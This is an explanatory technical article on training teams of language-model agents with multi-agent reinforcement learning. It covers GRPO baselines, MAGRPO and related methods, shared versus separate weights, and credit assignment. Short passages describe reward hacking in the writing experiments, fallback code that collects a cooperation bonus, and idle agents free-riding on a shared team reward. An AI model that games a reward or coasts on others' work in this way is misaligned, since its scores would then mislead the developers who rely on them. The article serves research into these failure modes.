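# Training teams of language-model agents with multi-agent reinforcement learning, and judging them by their behaviour

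## Teams of language-model agents and how reinforcement learning works

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is an agent when it acts over several steps, by writing messages, running tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, or picking moves in a game, and receives the result of each step as more text. Several agents working on one task form a team, and multi-agent reinforcement learning trains them together. The team attempts tasks many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

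In a small software team, for example, a planner reads a customer's request and lists the functions the program needs. A coder writes them, and a tester runs the code and sends the failures back to the coder. All three can be the same model with different prompts. The planner never receives the test output, and the tester receives only the information about the customer's request that the planner passes on. At the end, the program passes or fails a fixed set of checks.

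Companies already run far larger teams. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has a system called *Agent Swarm* in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task, runs up to 300 sub-agents in parallel and combines their results. A single task can involve more than 4,000 tool calls. In one demonstration, 300 sub-agents looked up the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and leaves the sub-agents unchanged.

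An even larger team produced the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which settled a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, having sent 2.7 million messages and generated roughly 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's staff helped organise the work by giving different versions of the problem to different groups and using the company's coding agent to carry useful insights between them. The proof is evidence of what a very large team can do, but we can't learn from it how to train one, because OpenAI did not disclose whether it had trained the agents to work together.

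### From a score to a change in behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language-model agent's policy consists of the model's weights and its prompt. The weights turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one of them. A rollout is a record of one complete attempt at a task, and a joint rollout records every agent in a team. Rewards are numbers given during the rollout or, more often, only at the end. Their sum over one rollout is the return. If the software team gets 1 for a program that passes the checks and 0 otherwise, the return is that 1 or 0.

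A return of 1 is more informative on a task that the team solves once in fifty attempts than on one that it nearly always solves. Training procedures therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on the task, from the return. The difference is called the advantage. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy, and it does not bias the update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

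The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to predict returns, and for language models that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. The method introduced there, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average return of those attempts as the baseline. It then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the returns spread around the average:

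$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group.

Suppose four rollouts return 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every return lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in the first and fourth rollouts gets +1, even those in a mistake the agent later repaired, and every token in the other two gets −1, even the sensible ones. The method relies on many such groups to average out these errors, since the effects of habits common to good and bad rollouts cancel and the effects of habits that distinguish them remain.

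If the returns are instead 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the lone success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick show that a group of $G$ rollouts with $k$ successes has mean $k/G$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. They also prove that the standard deviation sets the strength of the whole update. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all the rollouts agree, in which case the policy learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common. A policy that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all of eight attempts in about two cases out of three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would either all succeed or all fail.

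Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and a variant named Dr. GRPO leaves it out. The advantages in the first example would then be +0.5 and −0.5, and very hard and very easy tasks would count for less relative to tasks with an even split of successes and failures. The original method also limits changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction from its value at sampling time, and a penalty term discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

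This works in much the same way when the four rollouts are joint rollouts of a team. The returns are then the team's returns, and the planner, coder and tester all get the same +1 or −1.

### The standard model of a team

To reason about such teams in general, researchers use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present state and the agents' actions, and not on how the state came about. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds the model from these parts:

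- a set of agents, here the planner, the coder and the tester;
- a set of states, where a state is everything that is true of the task at one moment, such as the request, the files on disk and the unread messages;
- for each agent, a set of actions; one action from every agent makes a joint action;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action, so that saving a file changes the disk;
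- a reward function, which returns one number for the whole team;
- for each agent, a set of observations, the pieces of information that can reach it;
- an observation rule, which gives the probability of what each agent receives after a joint action;
- a horizon, the number of steps before the attempt ends;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. When the horizon is finite it can be 1, and then it drops out.

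In symbols, and in the same order, the model of a team with $n$ agents is

$$(I,\ S,\ A_1,\dots,A_n,\ T,\ R,\ \Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_n,\ O,\ H,\ \gamma)$$

with $T(s,\mathbf{a},s') = \Pr(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})$ for the chance that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into $s'$, $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ for the team's reward, and $O$ for the probability $\Pr(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a},s')$ of the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$.

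An agent cannot look up the state. It has only its history $h_i$, the record of its own past actions and observations, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The policy of the whole team is the product of the members' policies:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, each agent draws its action independently of the others once the histories are fixed. Any coordination must therefore come from how the policies were trained or from what the histories contain, including messages.

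*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) shows how the definition applies to language models. It trains teams of identical agents that work at the same time and can message one another at any time. The state consists of every agent's private task, history, message queue and remaining token allowance. An action is generated text, which may contain a tool call or a message. An agent observes its own task, its own tools' output, notifications and the messages it opens, but never a partner's reasoning. The horizon is finite because each agent has a limited number of tokens.

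Finding the best joint policy is feasible only for very small problems. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face seven different histories. That allows 128 deterministic policies per agent and 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five steps, by Amato's formula, there are more than $10^{18}$ pairs. In the worst case the difficulty grows roughly doubly exponentially, so practical methods start from some policy and improve it.

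### Training together, acting apart

During training, a developer can usually see all the agents' histories and policies, as well as the true state. Once the team is at work, each agent has only the information that reaches it. Centralised training with decentralised execution allows the training procedure to use any information, as long as the policy it produces needs only the agent's own history. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a set of combat tasks in a video game that became a standard test for earlier methods, defines the arrangement this way. One alternative is a fully centralised controller, which picks every agent's action from pooled information, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. The other is fully decentralised training, in which each agent learns by itself and treats its partners as part of the environment.

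In the StarCraft period, the centralised part of training was often a critic, a network that received the state and all agents' actions and estimated how well the team would do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such critics scale badly when actions and observations are long texts. Their method uses less computation to get its centralised estimate, because it averages the returns of a group of joint rollouts, as GRPO does. It compares whole teams only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own history.

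Even with central training, designers must choose what to reward. They can give every agent the same reward for the joint result, or reward each agent individually. For example, a tester might be rewarded for every bug it finds and a coder for every test its code passes. Individual rewards carry more information about each agent, but someone has to write one for every role, and they can discourage cooperation. A tester rewarded for each bug it finds gains nothing from warning the coder in advance. Jha and colleagues make the same distinction between a team reward that depends on whether at least one agent reaches the right answer and an individual reward for each agent's own success. Under the team reward, a message that helps a partner can raise the sender's return. However, a team reward does not show which agent's actions led to it, and an agent that did nothing receives it too.

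Several learners are also harder to train than one, whatever the reward. To the coder, the planner and the tester are part of the environment, and they keep changing as they learn. Suppose the tester has learned to check for empty inputs first because the coder always forgets them. Once the coder learns to handle empty inputs, checking for them first is wasted effort, even though the task has not changed. The tester's reports have changed too, so the coder must learn to read the new ones. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. Classical guarantees that learning settles down assume a single agent in a fixed environment, and Liu and colleagues point out that these guarantees do not apply to agents that learn independently side by side.

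### What is different about language models

Earlier multi-agent learners chose from a short list of actions, such as moving north, attacking or waiting, whereas a language agent's action is a text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no method can list them all or estimate a value for each. Treating every token as an action keeps the number of choices manageable but makes the rollout very long. Liu and colleagues instead treat a complete response as one action, which shortens the rollout but leaves an enormous set of actions. They regard the best way to define an action as an open question. Messages are also free text, so an agent can send a plan or a criticism, where older agents sent a few symbols. The team's membership can vary too. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration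 Traces*, points out that the standard Dec-POMDP has a fixed list of agents, while an orchestrator like Kimi's adds agents as part of its policy, and extends the definition with a list that changes over time.

A joint rollout of language agents takes more time and computation than a simulated StarCraft battle, because it requires thousands of generated tokens per agent and slow calls to outside tools. *FlexMARL* (Jiang, Sang and colleagues, 2026) measured the training of a team of shop-assistant agents for merchants at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Most interactions finished quickly, but the slowest took nearly 170 seconds and held up everything behind it. A few core agents handled over 76% of the requests while the others mostly waited. With a fixed share of hardware for each agent, average utilisation during the training phase was 18.8%. GRPO multiplies the computation needed, since a group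 of eight requires eight joint rollouts for every task.

Because training is expensive, experiments with careful controls tend to use small models and short tasks. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four agents on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. In the research literature up to May 2026, Zhang found mostly rollouts of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports rollouts of 4,000. Few details have been published about the largest teams, and results from the small experiments may not hold for them.

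Language agents also start with broad skills. A language model can read instructions, write code and explain itself before multi-agent training begins, whereas a StarCraft agent started with random weights and had to learn even that shooting was useful. This is why a few hundred updates can be enough to change how a team of language models works. But developers mostly trained the model to work alone or with a human user, not with copies of itself. Its prior skill also makes a trained team's success harder to interpret, because one member may have been able to solve the task alone before training.

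### One set of weights or several

The members of a team can share one model or each have their own. Separate full copies of a large model take a lot of memory, so members can instead share a frozen model and each have an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to it. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% of the original.

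If all agents share an adapter, every token any agent writes helps to train it, so both improvements in reading error messages and bad habits spread to the planner and the coder alike. The agents can still behave differently, but only because their prompts and histories differ. If each agent has its own adapter, training the tester doesn't change the coder's weights, and the roles can develop lasting differences in their weights, but each adapter learns only from its own agent's part of the rollouts.

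Agents trained without adapters can also either share parameters or have their own. Jha and colleagues use one set of weights for all agents and draw the agents' names at random for each attempt, so that the agents can't develop conventions tied to particular names. Liu and colleagues give each agent a policy with its own parameters. *AgentJet* (2026), a training framework, supports both approaches, and its developers tried both on Werewolves, a game of hidden roles.

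However the weights are arranged, two problems remain: how to train a team whose members share a single return, and how to tell afterwards what they have learned. The software team could get a return of 1 because its three agents rely on one another's work, or because the coder was good enough to succeed while ignoring the plan and never opening the tester's reports.

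## Training several agents on one shared reward

The most direct way to train a team on a single return is to give every agent the same advantage. Liu and colleagues do this in their method, Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (MAGRPO). It extends GRPO from single responses to joint responses, each made up of one response from every agent. One round of training runs as follows:

1. The procedure draws a task and gives each agent its own prompt for it.
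2. Each agent writes $G$ responses. The agents' first responses together make the first joint response, their second responses make the second, and so on.
3. A program or a reward model gives each joint response one score.
4. If the task has several turns, each of the $G$ joint rollouts continues separately. The agents receive new information, such as error messages, and write one more response each.
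5. For every turn, the procedure adds up the rewards from that turn to the end and subtracts the group's average.
6. It updates every agent's weights with the same resulting advantage.

Two equations cover steps 5 and 6:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g'=1}^{G} R_t^{(g')}, \qquad R_t^{(g)} = \sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} r_\tau^{(g)}$$

$$J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat{A}_t^{(g)} \log \pi_{\theta_i}\!\left(a_{i,t}^{(g)} \mid h_{i,t}^{(g)}\right)\right]$$

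Here $r_\tau^{(g)}$ is the team's reward at turn $\tau$ in joint rollout $g$, $H$ is the number of turns, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of agent $i$. Training raises $J$ for every agent. Each agent has its own response, history and weights, but the advantage is the same for all agents.

Suppose two agents summarise a post four times, with joint returns of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The mean return is 0.6, so the first attempt's advantage is +0.3. Both summaries from that attempt get this value, even if one was poor and the other made up for it.

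MAGRPO is simpler than GRPO because it does not divide by the standard deviation or use clipping. Liu and colleagues also set the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, to zero so that the policies could move further. However, the appendix to the full version lists a weight of 0.02 for the writing runs.

A small game illustrates the case for a shared reward. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Suppose a designer splits the total into individual rewards, giving each agent 5 when both choose A, but 6 to an agent that alone chooses B and 1 to its partner. When both are choosing A, either agent can then gain by switching to B, and the team ends up with 7. If both agents receive the full total instead, neither gains by switching. Other splits of the 10 and the 7 would also keep both agents on A, but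 the designer has to find one, and that gets harder with more agents and longer tasks.

### What the writing reward measures

In the writing experiments, two Qwen3-1.7B agents work in parallel without exchanging messages. On TLDR, a collection of Reddit posts, one agent writes a short summary and the other a detailed one. In the expansion task, they turn a scientific paper's abstract into an introduction, with one agent covering the background and the other the method. Liu and colleagues compared the trained pair with untrained systems, including a single Qwen3-4B model, which is roughly the size of the two agents combined. Returns are percentages of the maximum.

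| System | TLDR return | TLDR time | Expansion return | Expansion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 4B model | 36.7% | 6.6 s | 44.9% | 6.5 s |
| Pair in parallel | 23.2% | 2.1 s | 59.6% | 2.1 s |
| Pair in sequence | 21.7% | 4.3 s | 87.7% | 4.3 s |
| Pair with one round of discussion | 22.3% | 4.3 s | 76.6% | 4.3 s |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO | 94.5% | 2.1 s | 93.1% | 2.1 s |

The untrained parallel pair is as fast as the trained one, so the threefold speedup over the single model doesn't come from training. Training did increase the return, but the table doesn't include a single model trained on the same reward, so we can't tell from it whether that gain required two agents.

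The reward has three parts, all computed from the two texts alone. The structure score compares the detailed summary with the short one on two ratios, length and number of distinct words. A length ratio of 1.6 to 3.2 earns full marks. If either ratio falls outside its accepted range, the program stops and the other parts earn nothing. The style score is the share of the two texts' combined vocabulary that appears in both, excluding common function words. On TLDR, an overlap of 3% earns full marks. The coherence score counts how many of twelve categories of transition words, such as words of contrast or explanation, appear. The detailed summariser's prompt includes an instruction to use them.

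These rules explain much of the table. Copies of one model tend to write texts of similar length, which is wrong for TLDR but close to the ratio of 1.0 to 1.3 that gets full marks on the expansion task. The untrained parallel pair therefore scored only 25.9% for structure on TLDR but 71.5% on expansion. Training raised both scores to about 98%. Style hardly distinguished the systems on TLDR, where they all scored above 97%. On expansion, the trained pair scored slightly lower for coherence (69.7%) than the single model (71.1%).

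A return of 94.5% therefore shows that two agents who could not see each other's text learned to write texts with compatible lengths and vocabularies. An agent may do this by settling on a habitual length, whatever its partner writes. The reward does not compare the summaries with the post, so a high return is not evidence that they are accurate. A fluent pair of summaries of some other post would score just as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple reward leaves room for reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task better.

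### Writing code without seeing the partner's code

The coding reward is harder to satisfy with surface features because it includes running the program. Two Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agents each write one Python function at the same time. The main agent writes the function the problem requires, which may call a helper function named `aux` written by the other agent. The reward has four levels: both functions exist, the syntax is valid, the tests pass, and the main function uses the helper. A program has to clear each level to earn anything at the next.

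Liu and colleagues used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own set of problems that divide more naturally into two functions. HumanEval includes tasks as small as finding the length of a string, for which a helper has no real use. These are the average shares of tests passed:

| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model, untrained | 64.8% | 63.4% |
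| Single 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Pair of 3B models in parallel, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Pair of 3B models in sequence, untrained | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 75.0% |

This comparison is much better than the writing one because it includes a trained single model. With one turn, the pair scores lower than the single model on HumanEval but 4.5 points higher on CoopHumanEval, so the benefit of a team depends on whether the task can be divided. The last row is weaker evidence about teamwork because the pair could revise its code after outside feedback on errors and the single model could not. Repeated attempts also narrow the gap between training and a better workflow. When Liu and colleagues allowed ten attempts per problem, the untrained sequential pair solved 87.5% of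 CoopHumanEval at least once, the same share as the trained pair with feedback.

The cooperation score rose more steeply than the test results, from 22.7% for the untrained parallel pair to 83.4% on HumanEval. The programs behind that figure vary in how much they divide the work. For a problem that returns one of two values depending on whether a number is prime, the two functions do separate jobs: the helper tests for primality and the main function picks the value. For a problem about comparing two values of different types, the main function tries the helper and, if that fails, runs its own complete solution. Liu and colleagues call this a fallback and note that it protects small models against each other's errors. With a fallback, the pair can also earn the cooperation bonus when the main agent could have solved the problem alone.

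### Rewarding a discussion

MAGRPO's agents never read each other's work in these experiments. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, trained agents to discuss. Each agent first answers a question alone, then reads all the answers and revises its own, and the majority answer at the end counts as the team's. A verifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer in every turn. With $A$ agents, $T$ turns and a discount factor $\gamma$, the reward of agent $a$ for its answer $s_{ta}$ in turn $t$ is the expected value of

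$$\frac{1}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}\left(V(s_{ta}) + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} V(s_{t'j})\right)$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score. An agent receives the score of its own answer plus the average score of everyone's later answers. If an agent's first answer scores 0.2, the average in the second and last turn is 0.9, and nothing is discounted, its reward for the first answer is 0.55. Agents therefore share the rewards for what follows a message but not the reward for the message itself. The updates use PPO.

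Park and colleagues argue that agents have to learn to cooperate by training together. In a simplified game, they trained one agent against a fixed partner that cooperated 50 to 70% of the time. The agent mostly learned to act alone, whereas two agents that adapted to each other cooperated far more.

The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, on GSM8K (school mathematics) and ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another). Discussion did little for the untrained model. On GSM8K, 10.2% of its answers went from wrong to right in the second turn and 9.1% went from right to wrong. After training, the figures were 14.3% and 2.3%, so the larger change was that agents abandoned correct answers less often. Agents trained on ANLI also did better on GSM8K, reaching 72.0% after three turns of discussion, against 64.0% for untrained agents. Training by imitation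 instead, by fine-tuning a model on the best tenth of the untrained agents' discussions, lowered its accuracy by about 11 points.

Park and colleagues gave the agents the questions without discussion to check whether they had simply become better at mathematics. The untrained model scored 60.9% on GSM8K, and models trained for the second and third turns scored 60.4% and 61.1%. This is good evidence that training improved how the agents handle earlier answers, not their ability to solve a problem from scratch. It doesn't show whether the agents need partners, since a model that has learned to check and revise answers might do as well with several drafts of its own.

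They also tried bonuses for particular kinds of influence. A bonus for adopting a correct majority view raised the net share of such corrections from 17.6% to 19.2%, but the bonuses improved final accuracy only modestly.

### Acting and updating in sequence

Many teams work as a pipeline, in which a solver reads a planner's output before writing anything. Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *MARFT*, build the order of work into the update. For the agent in position $m$, their PPO objective uses the ratio

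$$\rho_m = \frac{\pi_{\theta_m}(a_m \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})}{\pi_{\theta_m^{\text{old}}}(a_m \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1})}$$

and maximises the smaller of $\rho_m\hat{A}$ and the same product with $\rho_m$ clipped to a narrow range around 1. The ratio compares how likely the agent's response is under the new and old weights, given what the earlier agents wrote. One critic estimates returns for the whole team.

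The method can also update one agent at a time. This takes longer but reduces non-stationarity, because each update accounts for the other agents' latest policies. Idealised versions of such updates provably never make the team worse, but Liao and colleagues note that this guarantee does not carry over to clipped PPO with a limited number of samples.

MARFT was tested on mathematics and coding with teams of two, three and four agents, using models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The baseline was independent PPO, which gives each agent its own critic. MARFT had the higher average score in all 24 combinations of benchmark and team size. However, many margins were small, and each score comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. For example, on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the two-agent team's score rose from 3.3% to 10%, or from one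 correct answer to three out of 30.

With shared weights, MARFT's average score across benchmarks fell from 48.0 with two agents to 45.9 with four. Liao and colleagues suspect that copies of one model add mostly redundant reasoning, but they did not measure this. They also found that agents given only a position in the sequence, with no role description, collected higher rewards for most of training than agents told to be a planner or a solver, so assigning roles can evidently slow learning, at least early on.

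### Which responses to compare

A group average is a fair baseline only if the responses in the group answer the same prompt, which they do when there is one turn. By the second turn, a coder's prompt contains different code and test results in each joint rollout, so a response can beat the average because it started from a better position. The multi-turn version of MAGRPO still averages over these different prompts. Grouping only responses to identical prompts doesn't help, because after the first turn every prompt is unique and each group contains one response.

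*STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by branching. In its method, AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), the acting agent writes four candidate responses to its current prompt at each turn. The training procedure scores all four, compares them only with one another, and continues the rollout from the best. This requires a useful score at every turn. The reward is only partly shared, because each agent gets the team's reward plus a reward for its own role. In a team of a coder and a tester, the team's reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes, and the tester's own reward is the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes.

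The results of Zhao and colleagues show that mixed groups are a serious problem on some tasks and harmless on others. An untrained team of Qwen3-8B agents solved 17.6% of CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The team solved 10.3% after training with the mixed groups of ordinary GRPO, and 18.1% after AT-GRPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the three figures were 16%, 30% and 96%. But on Plan-Path, which involves finding a route across a grid, ordinary GRPO reached 96% and AT-GRPO with shared weights reached 93%.

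Zhao and colleagues also report that a single agent trained with GRPO reached 47% on Plan-Path. The team's higher score is not all due to teamwork, because one of its agents could run code and the single agent could not. During training, the team's coding agent learned to write standard route-finding algorithms. In a comparison with MAPoRL on GSM8K, using Phi-3-mini, giving one agent a tool also raised accuracy more than either training method did. Zhao and colleagues' team of a reasoner and a tool user reached 84.4% before any training, compared with 81.0% for trained MAPoRL agents, and training with AT-GRPO added another 4.3 points.

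Even with identical starting points, one baseline may not suit every agent, because agents don't all act equally often. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a search team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or let an answer agent finish. Suppose the team attempts a question eight times and succeeds six times, and the verifier calls the search agent once in each of the two failures and in one success. The average return is 0.75 for the team but 0.33 over the search agent's calls. With the team's mean and standard deviation, the search agent's three advantages are +0.58, −1.73 and −1.73. The search agent is penalised for two of its three calls, largely because the verifier tends to call it on attempts that are already going badly.

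A badly placed baseline does not change the direction of the average update, but it makes individual updates larger and noisier. Feng and colleagues prove that, apart from a correction term that they found to be usually small, the average squared size of agent $k$'s update is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the team's mean and standard deviation and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those over the agent's own actions. In the example this comes to 2.1. Their remedy is to use $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for agent $k$, which brings the factor to 1 and the three advantages to +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. If every agent acts equally often in every rollout, as in MAGRPO's writing task, the two sets of statistics coincide and the remedy changes nothing. Nor does it estimate how much each agent contributed, which is the purpose of counterfactual and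 Shapley credit, methods that compare results with and without an agent's part.

On mathematics benchmarks, normalising per agent raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. On search questions, Feng and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.2% across four configurations, but most of it comes from one failed run. In that run, a team of three separate Qwen2.5-7B agents trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling its search agent and averaged 28.0%, against 43.8% with per-agent normalisation. Without that configuration, the relative gain is about 5%. Counting the calls to each agent revealed that the search agent had dropped out, which the low return alone would not have shown.

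### Shared or separate weights

All of these methods can train one set of weights for the whole team or one per agent. Several of the experiments varied this choice while keeping the training method and the tasks fixed:

| Experiment | Task | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.9% | 24.0% |
| | OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6% | 35.2% |
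| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| | OlympiadBench | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 62.3% | 60.7% |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Seven search benchmarks | 36.7% | 36.9% |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Seven search benchmarks | 42.5% | 43.8% |

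Zhao and colleagues conclude that separate weights suit roles that differ, such as coder and tester, and shared weights suit roles that overlap, such as two agents that both reason about mathematics. Their coding results fit this, but their mathematics results fit it only for the small model. With Qwen3-8B, separate weights did better than shared weights on AIME 2024 and equally well on OlympiadBench. In Feng and colleagues' mathematics results, the better option changes between the 4B and 8B models although the roles stay the same. Liao and colleagues compared one shared adapter with one adapter per agent. The shared adapter did better in 13 settings, separate adapters did better in 10, and the two tied in one. Most of these differences are a few points or less, and on a 30-problem contest like AIME, seven points is about two problems.

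The choice between shared and separate weights had a much larger effect on stability. With ordinary GRPO, the Qwen2.5-7B search team scored 41.5% with shared weights and 28.0% with separate weights, in the run where the agents stopped searching. Normalising per agent removed that gap. For a team of similar agents, there is little evidence that separate full models are worth the extra memory.

Separate weights make it possible to test how far the agents have specialised. On Plan-Path, Zhao and colleagues swapped the weights of the two trained 1.7B agents, so that each did the other's job, and the success rate fell from 96% to 6%. When they trained each agent alone and then put the two together, the success rate was only 16%. Joint training had clearly produced two policies that were not interchangeable, but the swap also gave each policy prompts and an output format that were not in its training.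 Some of the fall to 6% may therefore reflect unfamiliar instructions rather than the loss of a specialised skill.

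## Dividing a team's reward among its members

Credit assignment across agents means estimating each agent's contribution from the team's shared return, so that training can give each agent its own share.

Credit assignment across time divides credit among one agent's successive actions, rather than among teammates. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, illustrate it with a small task. An agent's first action picks one of two branches. On one branch, its last action determines whether it earns 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss does, so the last action deserves no credit for a win. In a team, several agents may act in the same turn, so a method that correctly identifies the second turn as decisive may still not show whether the planner's message or the coder's function made the difference. Teams that work over many turns need to assign credit across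 both turns and agents. PROVE gives credit turn by turn, while M-GRPO extends GRPO to a main agent and its sub-agents.

### How an idle agent gets a positive advantage

Suppose a coder writes a program and a tester checks it. Sometimes the tester runs the code and reports the failures, and sometimes it replies that the code looks fine without running it. The team succeeds 90% of the time when the tester runs the code and 80% of the time when it doesn't.

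A GRPO group might contain two joint rollouts, one with a working tester and one with an idle tester. In 74% of such groups, both rollouts have the same result and the policy learns nothing. In 18%, only the rollout with the working tester succeeds. In the remaining 8%, only the rollout with the idle tester succeeds, because the coder happened to get the code right, and the update makes idling more likely. Updates therefore favour idling in about three in ten of the groups from which the policy learns anything.

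Over many groups, the team reward favours working, because 18 is more than 8. But it takes about 100 rollouts of each kind before the difference of ten percentage points is twice its standard error. If the coder improves until it succeeds equally often without help, the team reward no longer favours working. A small penalty on length would then be enough to make the tester a lazy agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, give this risk of free-riding as a reason to divide the reward.

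### Difference rewards and Shapley values

Two rules for dividing a reward long predate language agents. Suppose a planner alone scores 0.2 on a task, a coder alone scores 0.6, and the two together score 1.0.

A difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without the agent, or with a fixed default action in its place:

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here $N$ is the whole team and $v$ is the score of a set of agents. The planner gets 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the coder gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. These add up to 1.2, more than the 1.0 the team earned, because both agents receive full credit for the 0.2 they earn only by working together.

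The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the agents could have joined. If the planner joins first it adds 0.2, and if it joins second it adds 0.4, so its share is 0.3. The coder adds 0.6 or 0.8, so its share is 0.7. In general,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

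| Rule | Planner | Coder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team reward for both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Difference reward | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Shapley values add up to the team's score, provided an empty team scores 0. They give equal shares to interchangeable agents and nothing to an agent that never changes the score. Difference rewards can add up to less or more than the team's score. If two searchers find the same decisive fact, removing either one doesn't change the score, so both get a difference reward of 0, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

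For training, though, the shares may not need to add up to the team's score. The score without the planner doesn't depend on anything the planner wrote, so subtracting it works like a baseline, and on average the update still pushes the planner towards a better team result. Shapley values lack this property because, in the example, they average the planner's difference reward with its solo score. Suppose the planner starts writing complete solutions into its plans. Its solo score rises to 0.5, but the coder copies its mistakes and the team's score falls to 0.9. The planner's difference reward falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but its Shapley value rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the Shapley rule rewards a change that made the team worse.

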